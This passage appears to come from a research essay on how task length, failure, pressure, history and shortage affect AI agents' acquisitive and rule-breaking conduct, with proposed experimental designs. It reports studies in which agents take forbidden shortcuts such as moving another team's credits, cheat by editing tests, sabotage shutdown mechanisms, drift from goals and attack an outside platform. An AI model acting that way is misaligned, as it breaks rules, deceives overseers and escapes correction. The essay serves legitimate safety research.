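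Without such a prediction, a high rate in long runs is hard to interpret. Desai and colleagues found that in 13.8% of their runs, agents took at least one action that looked like an attempt to exploit the environment or the grader. If each project had ten stages, a constant chance of about 1.5% per stage would produce that figure.

Checkpoints in which every earlier stage succeeded would predict the full run poorly, because agents can also acquire things after they have failed. Suppose an agent fails 20% of stages and keeps working. In each stage, it fills in the form 2% of the time if no earlier stage has failed and 20% of the time if one has. From checkpoints with no earlier failures, the experimenter would predict 0.08 requests over four stages, but the full run would average 0.27. The agent would seem to become more acquisitive as the task went on, although only its record of failures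 had changed. The experimenter therefore also needs checkpoints from the agent's own runs, including failed ones, in the proportions in which they occur.

The comparison also depends on what the agent already has. Suppose that an agent without access to the pool of computing time has a 30% chance of buying it at the start of each stage. Four separate stages, each started without access, would produce 1.2 purchases on average. In a full run where access lasts, the agent can buy it only once and has a 76% chance of doing so. The checkpoints should therefore preserve the agent's credits and permissions, even if the experimenter repairs its work. The comparison should count only stages in which the agent could still buy access.

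The checkpoint must also specify how much more work the agent should expect. An experimenter measuring success can tell the agent that the job ends after the current stage, but in a test of acquisition this would remove one of the main reasons to acquire anything. A higher acquisition rate in the full run could then come from the longer history, the inherited state or the expectation of more work.

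To separate these explanations, the experimenter can extend the earlier test in which copies of one saved state receive different announcements about later work. Some copies would keep the full history and others only a short factual record, and the experimenter would tell half of each group that more work follows the next stage. The experimenter would then count requests for extra credits over the same number of steps for each copy, as Min and colleagues counted specific actions in their experiment on blocked and repeated actions.

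Acquisitive actions may be rare, so this would take many continuations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 6%, the experimenter would need about 370 continuations in each condition. They should come from many saved states, since continuations from the same state are not independent.

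## Varying task length during training

An experimenter can also vary task length during training, which can change the agent itself. Suppose one agent trains on jobs of ten invoices and another on jobs of a hundred. If the second agent learns to fill in the form for extra credits, it may keep doing so even on jobs of ten.

Testing both agents at both lengths separates the effects of training from the effects of the current job's length. If the agents behave differently on the same ten-invoice job, the difference must come from their training. If one agent behaves differently on the short and long jobs, it is responding to the job's length.

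An agent can carry habits learned in short tasks into longer ones. In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained web-browsing agents with a limit of 5, 10 or 20 steps per task. The agent trained with the 5-step limit often stopped too early, even when tested with a much higher limit.

Training on long tasks can also make an agent worse at short ones. In *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026), agents that learned by imitation became clearly worse at reaching nearby goals as their training goals became more distant, while agents that learned from rewards declined less. Distance alone did not account for these results. The paper's hypothesis is that the relationship between actions and goals becomes less informative. A step towards a faraway place is also a step towards many other places, so it teaches an agent little about how to reach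 any one of them.

### When reward comes only at the end

In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts tasks and the training algorithm makes the actions in well-rewarded attempts more likely. Many agent tasks give a single reward at the end, and only for complete success. By the p^n formula, an agent with 95% step accuracy earns a reward on about 60% of ten-step tasks but about 0.6% of hundred-step tasks.

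GRPO, a common training algorithm, has the agent attempt the same task several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt gets the same score, none is above average, so none is reinforced. With eight attempts per group, this would happen in about 2% of groups for the ten-step task and 95% for the hundred-step task. Every attempt can also succeed if a task is easy enough, so the agent may learn little from very short tasks too.

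Even when the agent earns a reward, the algorithm has to determine which actions deserve credit. Simple methods credit or blame every action in the attempt. If an agent makes 49 correct moves and then a fatal mistake, training discourages all 50. *Agentic ESOpt* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the random variation in each update grows roughly in proportion to the number of actions, assuming that no single action has much influence on the result. Under that assumption, a task ten times as long needs about ten times as many attempts for an equally precise update.

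An agent trained on longer tasks may therefore learn less. If it then takes fewer acquisitive actions than an agent trained on short tasks, this could be because it is less competent.

### The same reasoning over more steps

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the effect of task length on training in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML. They built tasks with the same decision rules and reasoning structure that differed only in how many actions an agent needed to succeed. Increasing the length alone made training severely unstable.

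*On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* used Sudoku, web navigation and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles out of the way to free a blocked car. According to WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), a summary of the study, performance collapsed when agents trained on the third and fourth levels of length, but not when they trained on the first two. In Sudoku, those longer levels had 20 to 30 empty cells.

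Letting the agent take several actions in a single turn, such as filling three cells at once, made training more stable. So did dividing the task into subgoals, such as completing one three-by-three block, and rewarding each of them. Agents that trained with fewer effective steps also did better on longer tasks. WisPaper reports that a model trained on puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells could solve puzzles with 45, but that agents struggled when a puzzle required a new solving technique.

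Bundling actions reduces the number of decisions in the same puzzle, while rewarding subgoals makes rewards more frequent. The success of subgoal rewards suggests that much of the harm from length comes from having a single reward at the end. Lengthening training tasks without adding rewards changes both the number of decisions and the frequency of rewards.

Steps can also differ in difficulty even when the rules stay the same. A Sudoku with more empty cells gives the player fewer numbers to work from, so the early moves may take more searching. Zheng and colleagues ran a similar experiment with fewer empty cells, using a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters and 32 training puzzles at each length. The table shows the share of new puzzles the model solved.

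| Training method | 5 empty cells | 10 empty cells | 15 empty cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 31% | 10% |
| PPO | 91% | 56% | 0% |
| GRPO, better of two settings | 85% | 68% | 41% |
| Evolution strategies | 90% | 63% | 53% |

If every set of five cells were as hard as the first, the untrained model would have solved about 40% of the ten-cell puzzles and 26% of the fifteen-cell ones, but it did worse. The longer puzzles were probably harder per step. A growing history is unlikely to explain the gap, because the current board contains everything a player needs.

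The choice of algorithm mattered a great deal at the longest length, fifteen cells. PPO trains an additional model to predict, at each point in an attempt, how much reward will follow. With so few rewards to learn from, those predictions were useless, and the agent ended up worse than it had started. Evolution strategies make random changes to the agent's weights, test the altered versions and move the weights towards the changes that scored well. This method scores each attempt as a whole, so it does not have to divide credit among the actions.

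Zheng and colleagues tested each trained model three times, but this does not show how much the results would vary if they repeated the training, so PPO's collapse could be partly bad luck. Still, an experimenter who used only PPO could easily mistake the failure of one algorithm for a general effect of training on long tasks.

### Why direct training on long chains loses its signal

*h1* lengthens tasks by chaining school mathematics problems, with each answer supplying a number for the next problem. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters earned a reward only if its final answer was right. Before this training, the model solved 83% of single problems but only 3.6% of five-problem chains, far below the 39% expected if errors were independent. It would therefore earn about 23 times as many rewards from single problems as from the same number of attempts at five-problem chains.

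Training directly on the five-problem chains did not help. The table compares this with other ways of spending the same amount of compute.

| Training problems | Success on five-problem chains |
|---|---|
| No further training | 3.6% |
| Single problems only | 3.9% |
| Five-problem chains only | 1.5% |
| Random mix of all five lengths | 0.0% |
| Each length in turn, from one to five | 9.8% |

The paper explains this with a simplified model of training in which the signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to N × s, where N is the number of attempts per update and s is the chance of success. If every added problem multiplies s by some factor below one, N has to grow exponentially with chain length to compensate. For example, if each added problem halves the success rate, adding ten problems means each update needs 1,024 times as many attempts.

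Increasing the length gradually avoids this. By the time the model starts on four-problem chains, it can already solve many three-problem ones, so more of its attempts reach the fourth problem. Training only on chains of up to three problems raised its success on four-problem chains from 6.7% to 15.6%. In the simplified model, the number of attempts per update then has to grow only in proportion to length, as it would if every correct step were rewarded. The proof assumes that each length requires a separate skill and that the model doesn't forget what it learned at shorter lengths.

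Gradually increasing task length during training complicates comparisons, because the agent also trains on all the shorter tasks. If it behaves differently from an agent trained only on short tasks, the variety of lengths or their order could be the reason.

The amount of training needed for longer problems sometimes grows more slowly than exponentially. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, trained models to pick out which of several statements followed from a set of facts, and varied the depth of the proof. The number of updates a model needed to reach 90% accuracy grew as a power of the depth, with an exponent of 1.05 for the simplest logic and 2.60 for the richest. Doubling the depth therefore required about twice as many updates for the simplest logic and six times as many for the richest.

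Changing proof depth comes closest to changing length alone in the simplest logic, because each inference has one premise and the proof is a single chain. In richer logics a proof can branch, so a deeper proof may contain many more inferences. The multiple-choice format also keeps rewards from becoming as rare as they do in long chains with a single numerical answer, because a model that guesses is sometimes right.

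### Learning from examples of long tasks

An experimenter can avoid rare rewards by training the agent to imitate correct actions. Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026) did this in *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, using workflows in which an agent sorts and filters tables with tools. Each training example shows the current tables and the correct next action, so the agent doesn't have to find that action itself.

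The two smaller models trained on 800 example actions at every workflow length. These came from 200 workflows of four actions, 100 of eight or 50 of sixteen, so the training set with the longest workflows included a quarter as many workflows as the one with the shortest. The examples also contain different amounts of text, because there are more tables to display late in a long workflow.

A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on four-action workflows completed all 20 test workflows of that length, 5 of 20 with eight actions and none of 20 with sixteen. Training on sixteen-action workflows raised the sixteen-action result to 17 of 20. But the model trained on four-action workflows completed 18 of those 20 without longer training when the display hid the contents of tables that the next action did not need. It could mostly choose the right actions but struggled with a screen full of tables,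 which it had not seen in training. The shorter display also gave a hint about which table to use, so reducing clutter may not explain the whole improvement.

Longer examples can also change how persistent an agent is. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a stronger model's completed command-line runs. They cut off the same set of runs after about 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens, then gave each resulting agent eight attempts at every test task.

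| Training cutoff | Successful attempts | Successes after recovering from a failure | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 78 | 61 | 10 hours |
| 8,000 tokens | 97 | 72 | 22 hours |
| 12,000 tokens | 111 | 82 | 35 hours |
| 16,000 tokens | 110 | 83 | 51 hours |

Agents trained on longer examples more often recovered from failures and went on to succeed. But recoveries made up 78% of successes at the shortest cutoff and 75% at the longest, so they rose roughly in line with total successes. To show that longer examples specifically improve recovery, one would need to divide each agent's recoveries by the number of failures it met.

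The longest examples also led agents to keep working unnecessarily. Successful attempts took 10.8 turns on average at the 12,000-token cutoff and 12.7 at 16,000. Differences in which tasks the agents solved could explain that gap, but Dang and colleagues also found that agents continued needlessly on easy tasks. The shortest examples made agents stop too early.

Shen and colleagues saw a similar pattern with step limits, which leave the task unchanged. In their larger experiment on web tasks, agents trained with a fixed limit of 10 steps succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 45% for a fixed limit of 30. The agent with the 30-step limit began exploring aimlessly. Gradually raising the limit from 10 to 30 produced a 65% success rate.

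A step limit also affects which runs the agent learns from. Shen and colleagues trained only on successful runs, so a limit of five steps excluded every success that would have taken six or more. This left the agent with fewer and shorter examples, which may be why it learned to stop early.

Persistence confounds research on acquisitive actions, because an agent that keeps working after finishing the invoices has more chances to request extra credits through the form. Counting requests per opportunity reduces this problem.

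### Which quantity to equalise

Suppose an agent trains on 1,000 ten-step jobs, and the experimenter wants to give another agent the same amount of training on hundred-step jobs. Both agents get 99% of steps right. A mistake forfeits the reward but does not end the job. Each turn adds 500 tokens to a history that the model rereads in full.

| Training | Episodes | Actions | Rewards | Tokens read |
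|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short jobs | 1,000 | 10,000 | 904 | 28 million |
| Long jobs, equal episodes | 1,000 | 100,000 | 366 | 2.5 billion |
| Long jobs, equal actions | 100 | 10,000 | 37 | 250 million |
| Long jobs, equal rewards | 2,471 | 247,000 | 904 | 6.2 billion |
| Long jobs, equal tokens | 11 | 1,100 | 4 | 28 million |

Short and long jobs can match in only one column at a time, because a long job contains more actions per episode, brings fewer rewards per action and uses more tokens per action. The balance also shifts during training. If step accuracy rises to 99.9%, the agent earns a reward on 99% of short jobs and 90% of long ones, so equal numbers of episodes bring nearly equal rewards.

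Real experiments show the same imbalance. Zheng and colleagues used equal numbers of training puzzles, but GRPO's computation more than tripled between five and fifteen empty cells, and training time rose from 5.4 to 19 hours. *h1* compares training sets with the same total number of problems but different shares of long ones. Sets with more short problems could produce nearly the same accuracy, but only after the model trained on more tokens.

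If the agent can acquire something once per job, the number of episodes is the most natural quantity to equalise, because it determines how often the agent receives the offer. Equalising the number of actions instead would give the agent with long jobs only a tenth as many chances to learn what happens when it accepts. If the algorithm learns only from successful runs, the experimenter can also equalise rewards by randomly leaving out 538 of the 904 successful short runs. Both agents would then learn from 366 successful runs, although the long runs would still contain ten times as many actions.

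The comparison is worth repeating with both agents taking the same number of actions in training. If agents with long training jobs acquire more in both versions, the amount of practice is a less likely explanation. The experimenter can also save copies of each agent throughout training and compare copies with the same step accuracy. Matching them on whole-task success instead would favour the agent with long jobs, because it needs a much lower error rate per step to reach the same success rate.

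### Training and acquisitive actions

None of these studies measured acquisitive actions. The closest evidence comes from Shen and colleagues, whose agent made more web searches and returned to earlier pages more often after its training limit rose to 30 steps. But these actions gathered information for the current task, not resources or access beyond what the task required.

Suppose the agent can buy the earlier pool of computing time during training, and the pool recovers its price in a hundred-step job but not in a ten-step one. If saved credits count towards the reward, the agent trained on long jobs will tend to learn to buy the pool, and the agent trained on short jobs will tend to learn to decline it. The experimenter can then offer the pool in a new ten-step job. An agent that buys it at a loss has carried over a habit from its long training jobs.

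Such a habit could come from training on jobs of a single length, and would not necessarily mean that the agent values resources for their own sake. If every training job had a hundred steps, buying the pool was always right and the agent never had a reason to check the length. A second agent trained on a mixture of short and long jobs would have that reason. If it buys the pool only in long jobs, the first agent's habit probably came from the lack of variety in its training.

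To test whether long tasks make agents more acquisitive even when acquisition is never rewarded, the experimenter can leave the pool out of training and introduce it only in the test. Each condition needs several separately trained agents because chance events early in training can affect everything an agent learns later. Running more test jobs with a single agent cannot correct for this.

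## How failure, obstruction and shortage change conduct

A longer task usually brings more failures, more text in the agent's context and a different risk of running out of credits. These differences matter mainly if they change how the agent behaves. Researchers have tested whether they do by varying obstruction, pressure, history and shortage directly, mostly in short tasks. Some of these factors alone change conduct enough to look like an effect of length.

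### When the permitted route is blocked

*Instrumental Choices* used seven tasks of the kind a remote office assistant might get. Each had an official way to finish and a shortcut. In one, a team was about to exceed its cloud budget. The agent could scale down services and request an extension, or it could use a tool to move credits from another team, which normally required the finance department's approval. Ten models attempted every task three times in each of eight versions, for a total of 210 runs per version. The table shows six of the versions.

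| Version | Runs in which the agent took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route works | 1.9% |
| Same, but the official route is blocked | 17.6% |
| Same as the first, but the prompt calls success critical | 1.9% |
| Policy on the shortcut is vague | 6.7% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless for the task | 0.5% |

Blocking the official route raised the rate of shortcuts about ninefold, while telling agents that success was critical made no difference. When the shortcut was permitted, agents hardly ever took it unless it helped them finish, which suggests they were mostly trying to complete the task, not gathering resources whenever they could. Models differed widely. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 shortcuts across all eight versions, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 took none.

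All of these tasks were short and did not vary in length. But if an agent's earlier mistakes blocked its route more often in long tasks, the effect of blocking could easily look like an effect of length.

The order of events helps identify such cases. Of the 83 shortcuts supported by transcript review, 74 came after the agent had tried the official route. In one blocked version of the cloud-budget task, the official steps left the team 500 credits short. GLM-5.1 then took the credits from the other team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task incomplete. An experimenter studying length should therefore record whether the official route was still open each time an agent took an acquisitive action.

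The blocked version was an extreme case, because agents could rarely finish without the shortcut. An error that only adds a few steps might have a much smaller effect. Having an acceptable way to stop also matters. In a follow-up on three of the tasks, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 blocked runs, but in only 4 of 18 when they could complete the task by reporting the blockage. A reminder of the policy had the same effect, though with so few runs neither estimate is precise. Letting agents file such a report in both the short and long versions of a task would probably make acquisitive actions depend less on failures.

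### Pressure to keep going

Long tasks require persistence, so developers often instruct agents not to stop early. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested what such instructions do when an agent cannot finish within the rules. In one of its three tasks, the agent had to shrink a store of records below a size limit. The store would still be too large after every permitted deletion, and the only other records were under a legal hold.

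The persistence prompt instructed the agent not to leave the task unfinished. Whenever the agent tried to stop before reaching the goal, the software prompted it to continue, up to six times. Across four models, the share of runs with violations rose from 29.2% to 58.3%. For the only commercial model, it rose from 0% to 27.1%.

The prompt may have made agents more willing to break rules, but it also gave them more chances to do so. If 29.2% of agents broke a rule before the first reminder, and each of the six reminders gave the remaining agents an 8.4% chance of breaking one, the total would reach 58.3% with no change in willingness from one reminder to the next. Reporting how many agents broke a rule before their first reminder would show how much the repeated reminders contributed.

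Persistence can also create a correlation between run length and misconduct. On a separate set of ten hard optimisation problems, the same kind of prompt raised the average number of tool calls from 12.8 to 32.5. If the prompt also lengthened runs in the rule-breaking tasks, it would have caused both the longer runs and the violations. Experiments comparing task lengths should use the same completion instructions and number of reminders in both versions. All the rule-breaking tasks were impossible to complete within their rules, so the results do not show that persistence causes violations when an agent can finish properly.

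Lee and colleagues also varied how a simulated user responded at checkpoints. Among the three open-weight models, the violation rate was 41.7% when the user asked the agent to justify its last action and 65.3% when the user expressed trust and told it to carry on. A long job with the same number of check-ins as a short one has less oversight per step, which could increase misconduct for reasons unrelated to the agent's plans. Checking in after every ten invoices, whatever the total, would keep oversight constant.

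Telling an agent that it has failed may have less effect than an actual obstacle. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave five models small programming tasks in which one of the five tests contradicted the specification. Three of the models cheated in 65% to 86% of episodes, by editing the tests or writing code to satisfy the contradictory one. Messages about repeated failure or threats of shutdown had no statistically significant effect after correction for multiple comparisons. But the other two models never cheated, and the three that did were already cheating often, so the experiment had limited ability to detect an increase.

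Adding one sentence that gave the specification priority over the tests eliminated cheating in all 280 episodes of a later test with seven models. Much of the cheating therefore depended on the instructions leaving this priority open. *CheatBench* (2026) found a similar sensitivity to instructions in a chess task, where cheating fell sharply when the prompt asked agents to show their ability against other players instead of telling them to beat the best chess programs. Longer tasks often have longer instructions, with more places for two requirements to conflict. An experimenter who adds stages should state in both the short and long versions which requirement takes priority.

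### Shutdown with work unfinished

An agent that is shut down can't finish its task, so an agent with more work left might have more reason to resist. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials across thirteen models. The models had a simple task, in an environment with a mechanism that would shut them down before they finished. Some models sabotaged the mechanism to complete the task, in certain cases even after being explicitly told not to interfere with it.

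Thorstad (2026) notes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that an instruction to allow shutdown cut resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. The instruction's wording and position also affected resistance.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers ambiguous instructions as a simpler explanation than a drive to survive. The researchers used a similar environment, in which a model had to keep requesting maths problems and submit all the answers at the end. Partway through, a message said that the next request would shut the model down. The instructions did not say whether finishing the problems or accepting shutdown mattered more.

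| Condition | Gemini 2.5 Pro immediately made the request |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| Same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown only after it has submitted its answers | 100% |

This measure is strict because it counts even looking at the files before complying as a failure. When the priority was made clear, or the work was already finished, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time. Google DeepMind's researchers concluded that the environment provides little evidence that models value their own survival, although they did not rule out a mild preference for it.

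A commenter on the post objected that a model can recognise that staying on would help it finish and still give more weight to a clear instruction. If so, obeying a clearer instruction does not show that the model lacked instrumental reasoning. Someone replied by distinguishing two kinds of instrumental reasoning. A model may resist shutdown because it would interrupt the current task, or because training has given the model a general tendency to preserve itself. They argued that the first kind was enough to explain the results. Even the first kind matters for a study of task length, because adding more unfinished work should strengthen it.

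None of these experiments directly tested whether more unfinished work leads to more resistance. Comparing shutdown before and after the maths task only contrasts some remaining work with none. In the invoice job, a shutdown after five invoices would leave five undone in the short version and 95 in the long one. The larger remainder increases the value of continuing. It could also make the instructions more ambiguous, since an agent might doubt that somebody who ordered a hundred invoices wants it to stop at five. The larger job may also seem more important, although the results for critical tasks in *Instrumental Choices* suggest that stating high stakes is not enough to change conduct.

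An experimenter could separate these explanations by announcing a shutdown after the fifth invoice in both versions. The system should save each finished invoice, because in Google DeepMind's environment the shutdown also threatened answers the model had worked out but not submitted. Half the agents in each version would be told clearly that shutdown takes priority. If agents with 95 invoices left resist shutdown more only without that instruction, the larger job probably affects how they resolve a conflict between instructions. If they also resist more with it, they seem to give the unfinished work more weight than a clear order.

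Another condition would assure agents that a colleague will process the remaining invoices, much as in the earlier test with announced stages. If this removes the difference between 5 and 95, agents mainly want somebody to finish the work. If the difference remains, they may care about continuing the work themselves or doubt that the colleague will do it well.

### What the agent has already done

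Late in a task, an agent has a longer record of its own behavior, which can influence what it does next even if little work remains. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied this in a stock-trading simulation. They instructed an agent to reduce the carbon emissions of a fund's investments, but first to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size. They varied the length of this profit phase up to 64 steps, then measured whether the agent returned to its original goal over the next ten steps.

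Longer profit phases led to more goal drift (departure from the original goal), though the strongest model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, showed almost none. The final phase always lasted ten steps, so having more steps ahead cannot explain the result. Much of the drift came from failing to sell old investments rather than from buying more, although the behavior resembles that of an agent that keeps accumulating money after it has enough.

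Arike and colleagues used two controls to test whether context length caused the drift. They replaced the profit phase with an equally long message that repeated a single token, and most drift scores were much lower than after a real profit phase. They also replaced the agent's earlier replies and tool calls with random text, and drift increased with the number of such replies. Models therefore seem to imitate their history. However, an agent that copies the random text can't call the trading tools, and failing to call them also counts as drift, so this control does not show an attachment to profit. Most of the correlations from this control were also not statistically significant.

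These models date from 2024. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests with 2025 models, which kept to their goal under pressures that had made an older model drift. But many became less reliable when they had to continue from that older model's history. After a 32-step opening phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the right investments within ten steps. After a 16-step phase, Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking did so too. The other models often invested new money correctly but did not sell what they had inherited.

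An invoice experiment could have the same problem if the agent legitimately collects credits before processing invoices. Collecting for fifty steps instead of five would give it more examples to imitate and a larger balance. To isolate the effect of the examples, the experimenter could vary the length of the collecting phase, then set every balance to the same amount and give every agent ten invoices.

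A violation earlier in the same conversation can have a similar effect. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), 70% of agents cheated on a problem after seeing a cheat accepted on the previous one, compared with 32% of agents whose first problem had an empty record. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. A long run leaves more time for a first violation to lead to others.

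Agents may also stop following a rule that appeared early in the conversation. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) gave models three requirements, such as including an incident number in every response, and five prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. The models then worked on a simulated software problem until Gamage asked for a detailed report between turns 5 and 25. Mistral Large 3 included the incident number every time, but it obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25.

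The difference between requirements and prohibitions is less general than this example suggests. Mistral's compliance with the ban on code blocks also fell, from 100% to 53%, but it hardly ever broke the bans on first-person pronouns and the word "however". Gemma 4 31B followed nearly all the rules at every depth. Including the incident number also gives a model an example to repeat, whereas avoiding bullet points leaves nothing visible to copy.

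The number of turns may not be what causes failures. In Gamage's regression, the amount of text predicted failures, but the number of turns did not. The type of text can also matter. In two other models, adding descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools increased violations, while similar amounts of more neutral material had less effect or none.

These were formatting rules, so a prohibition on taking credits might keep its influence longer. But if the invoice agent is told the rule only at the start, it may break it more often at the ninetieth invoice just because the rule's influence has faded. To test this, the experimenter can restate the rule just before each opportunity to take credits, in both short and long jobs. If late violations then fall to the early rate, fading instructions explain them better than a growing interest in credits.

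### The threat of running out

Shortage can make an agent take more risks or fewer, depending on how much time it has left. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* explains this using agents that must stop when their budget reaches zero. Such an agent cannot lose more than it has, so a nearly empty budget makes large gambles attractive. But running out also ends its chance to earn more, and that chance is worth more when many rounds remain.

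In one of the paper's examples, a player starts with $1 and chooses between two coins each round. The silver coin always pays $1. With the gold coin, the player is equally likely to win or lose $10. The table shows the average final balance for each opening choice, assuming the player makes the best choices afterwards. It also includes a richer player for comparison.

| Starting balance | Rounds | Gold first | Silver first |
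|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 3 | $6.88 | $6.50 |
| $1 | 10 | $10.00 | $11.00 |
| $20 | 3 | $22.00 | $23.00 |
| $20 | 10 | $29.00 | $30.00 |

Gambling on gold is the better choice only for a player with a low starting balance and few rounds. Either adding rounds or raising the balance makes silver better, so an experimenter who changed both could not tell which change had affected the player's choice. In an informal test of the $1 game, three reasoning models from 2025 chose gold with three rounds and silver with ten when they had time to think. When told to answer quickly, they chose silver in the three-round game too. Two models without extended reasoning chose silver at both lengths.

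A longer task can make an agent behave better if misconduct could get it shut down, because it has more to lose. Suppose a forbidden transfer is worth 5 credits and carries a 10% chance of ending the job, and each remaining step is worth 1 credit. An agent that cares only about credits should make the transfer with ten steps left but not with a hundred. In the earlier break-even calculation, a longer future made it worthwhile to buy the computing pool, which carried no such risk. The experimenter should therefore specify what happens if the agent is caught and keep that penalty the same at both lengths.

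The evidence that shortage changes how language models behave is less clear than the theory. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) placed agents in a simulated world where they could gather energy, share it or attack each other. In larger models, attack rates exceeded 80% when resources were extremely scarce. But attacking could help an agent survive in that world, so this shows agents responding to need, not accumulating more than they need.

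*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) found that agents had 58% higher odds of sending a misaligned message, such as a misstatement to a trading partner, when their stock was low. Low stock was not an experimental condition, so earlier decisions may have caused both the low stock and the messages. The association also weakened when other models judged the messages. Even if the association is real, it could arise because agents misstate facts to get supplies or because they check less carefully when busy.

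When agents are threatened with termination for a low pass rate, changing the number of tasks can also change their risk of termination. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) tested power-seeking over sequences of ten system-administration tasks. In some conditions, they warned agents that they would be terminated if their final pass rate was below 70%. Under the same rule, an agent with an independent 80% chance of passing each task would face a 12% risk of termination over ten tasks but less than 1% over a hundred. For an agent with a 60% chance, the risk would rise from 62% to about 97%.

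### Effects of length that work through failure and need

An experimenter who removes every failure and shortage is no longer studying ordinary long tasks. Outside the laboratory, long tasks may lead to misconduct because agents get stuck and run out of resources. Lee and colleagues cite the July 2026 incident in which agents in an OpenAI evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to solve their assigned tasks. The benchmark included problems that no model had solved, and a test with only solvable problems would not have reproduced that situation.

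Two effects are therefore worth measuring. The total effect of length is the whole change in conduct when a task gets longer, including any change that comes through failure or shortage. The direct effect is the change that remains when failure and shortage stay the same. The table gives the chance, at each opportunity, that an invoice agent fills in the form for extra credits in a short job and in three possible versions of a long one.

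| Job | Opportunities after a blockage | Rate without a blockage | Rate after a blockage | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 5% | 2% | 18% | 2.8% |
| Long, more blockages only | 30% | 2% | 18% | 6.8% |
| Long, all rates slightly higher | 30% | 4% | 20% | 8.8% |
| Long, higher rate only after blockages | 30% | 2% | 30% | 10.4% |

If length only adds blockages, the total effect is 4 percentage points and the direct effect is zero. If it also raises both rates by 2 points, the total effect is 6 points and the direct effect is 2. In the third case, the direct effect is zero without a blockage and 12 points after one. An experiment that removed all blockages would show no effect of length for this agent, even though its total effect is the largest of the three.

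The argument that agents will gather more resources when they have more time to use them is mainly about the direct effect of task length. Someone deciding whether to give an agent a month-long job needs to know the total effect, which also depends on how often the agent fails. A more capable agent that meets fewer blockages could show a much smaller total effect even with the same disposition, so results from one generation of models may not carry over to the next.

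The experimenter can estimate both effects by randomly assigning blockages to short and long jobs, at the same point in each. For the total effect, the experimenter can then weight the results by how often blockages occur in ordinary jobs of each length. This also requires knowing whether ordinary blockages resemble the assigned ones, since an agent may respond very differently to a missing password than to an impossible instruction.

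The experimenter should vary shortage separately from blockages, and count only requests for credits beyond the remaining need.

Including blockages can also reduce the number of runs needed. An experimenter needs about 1,140 runs at each length to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4% in unobstructed jobs, but only about 195 at each length to have the same chance of detecting a rise from 18% to 30% after a blockage.
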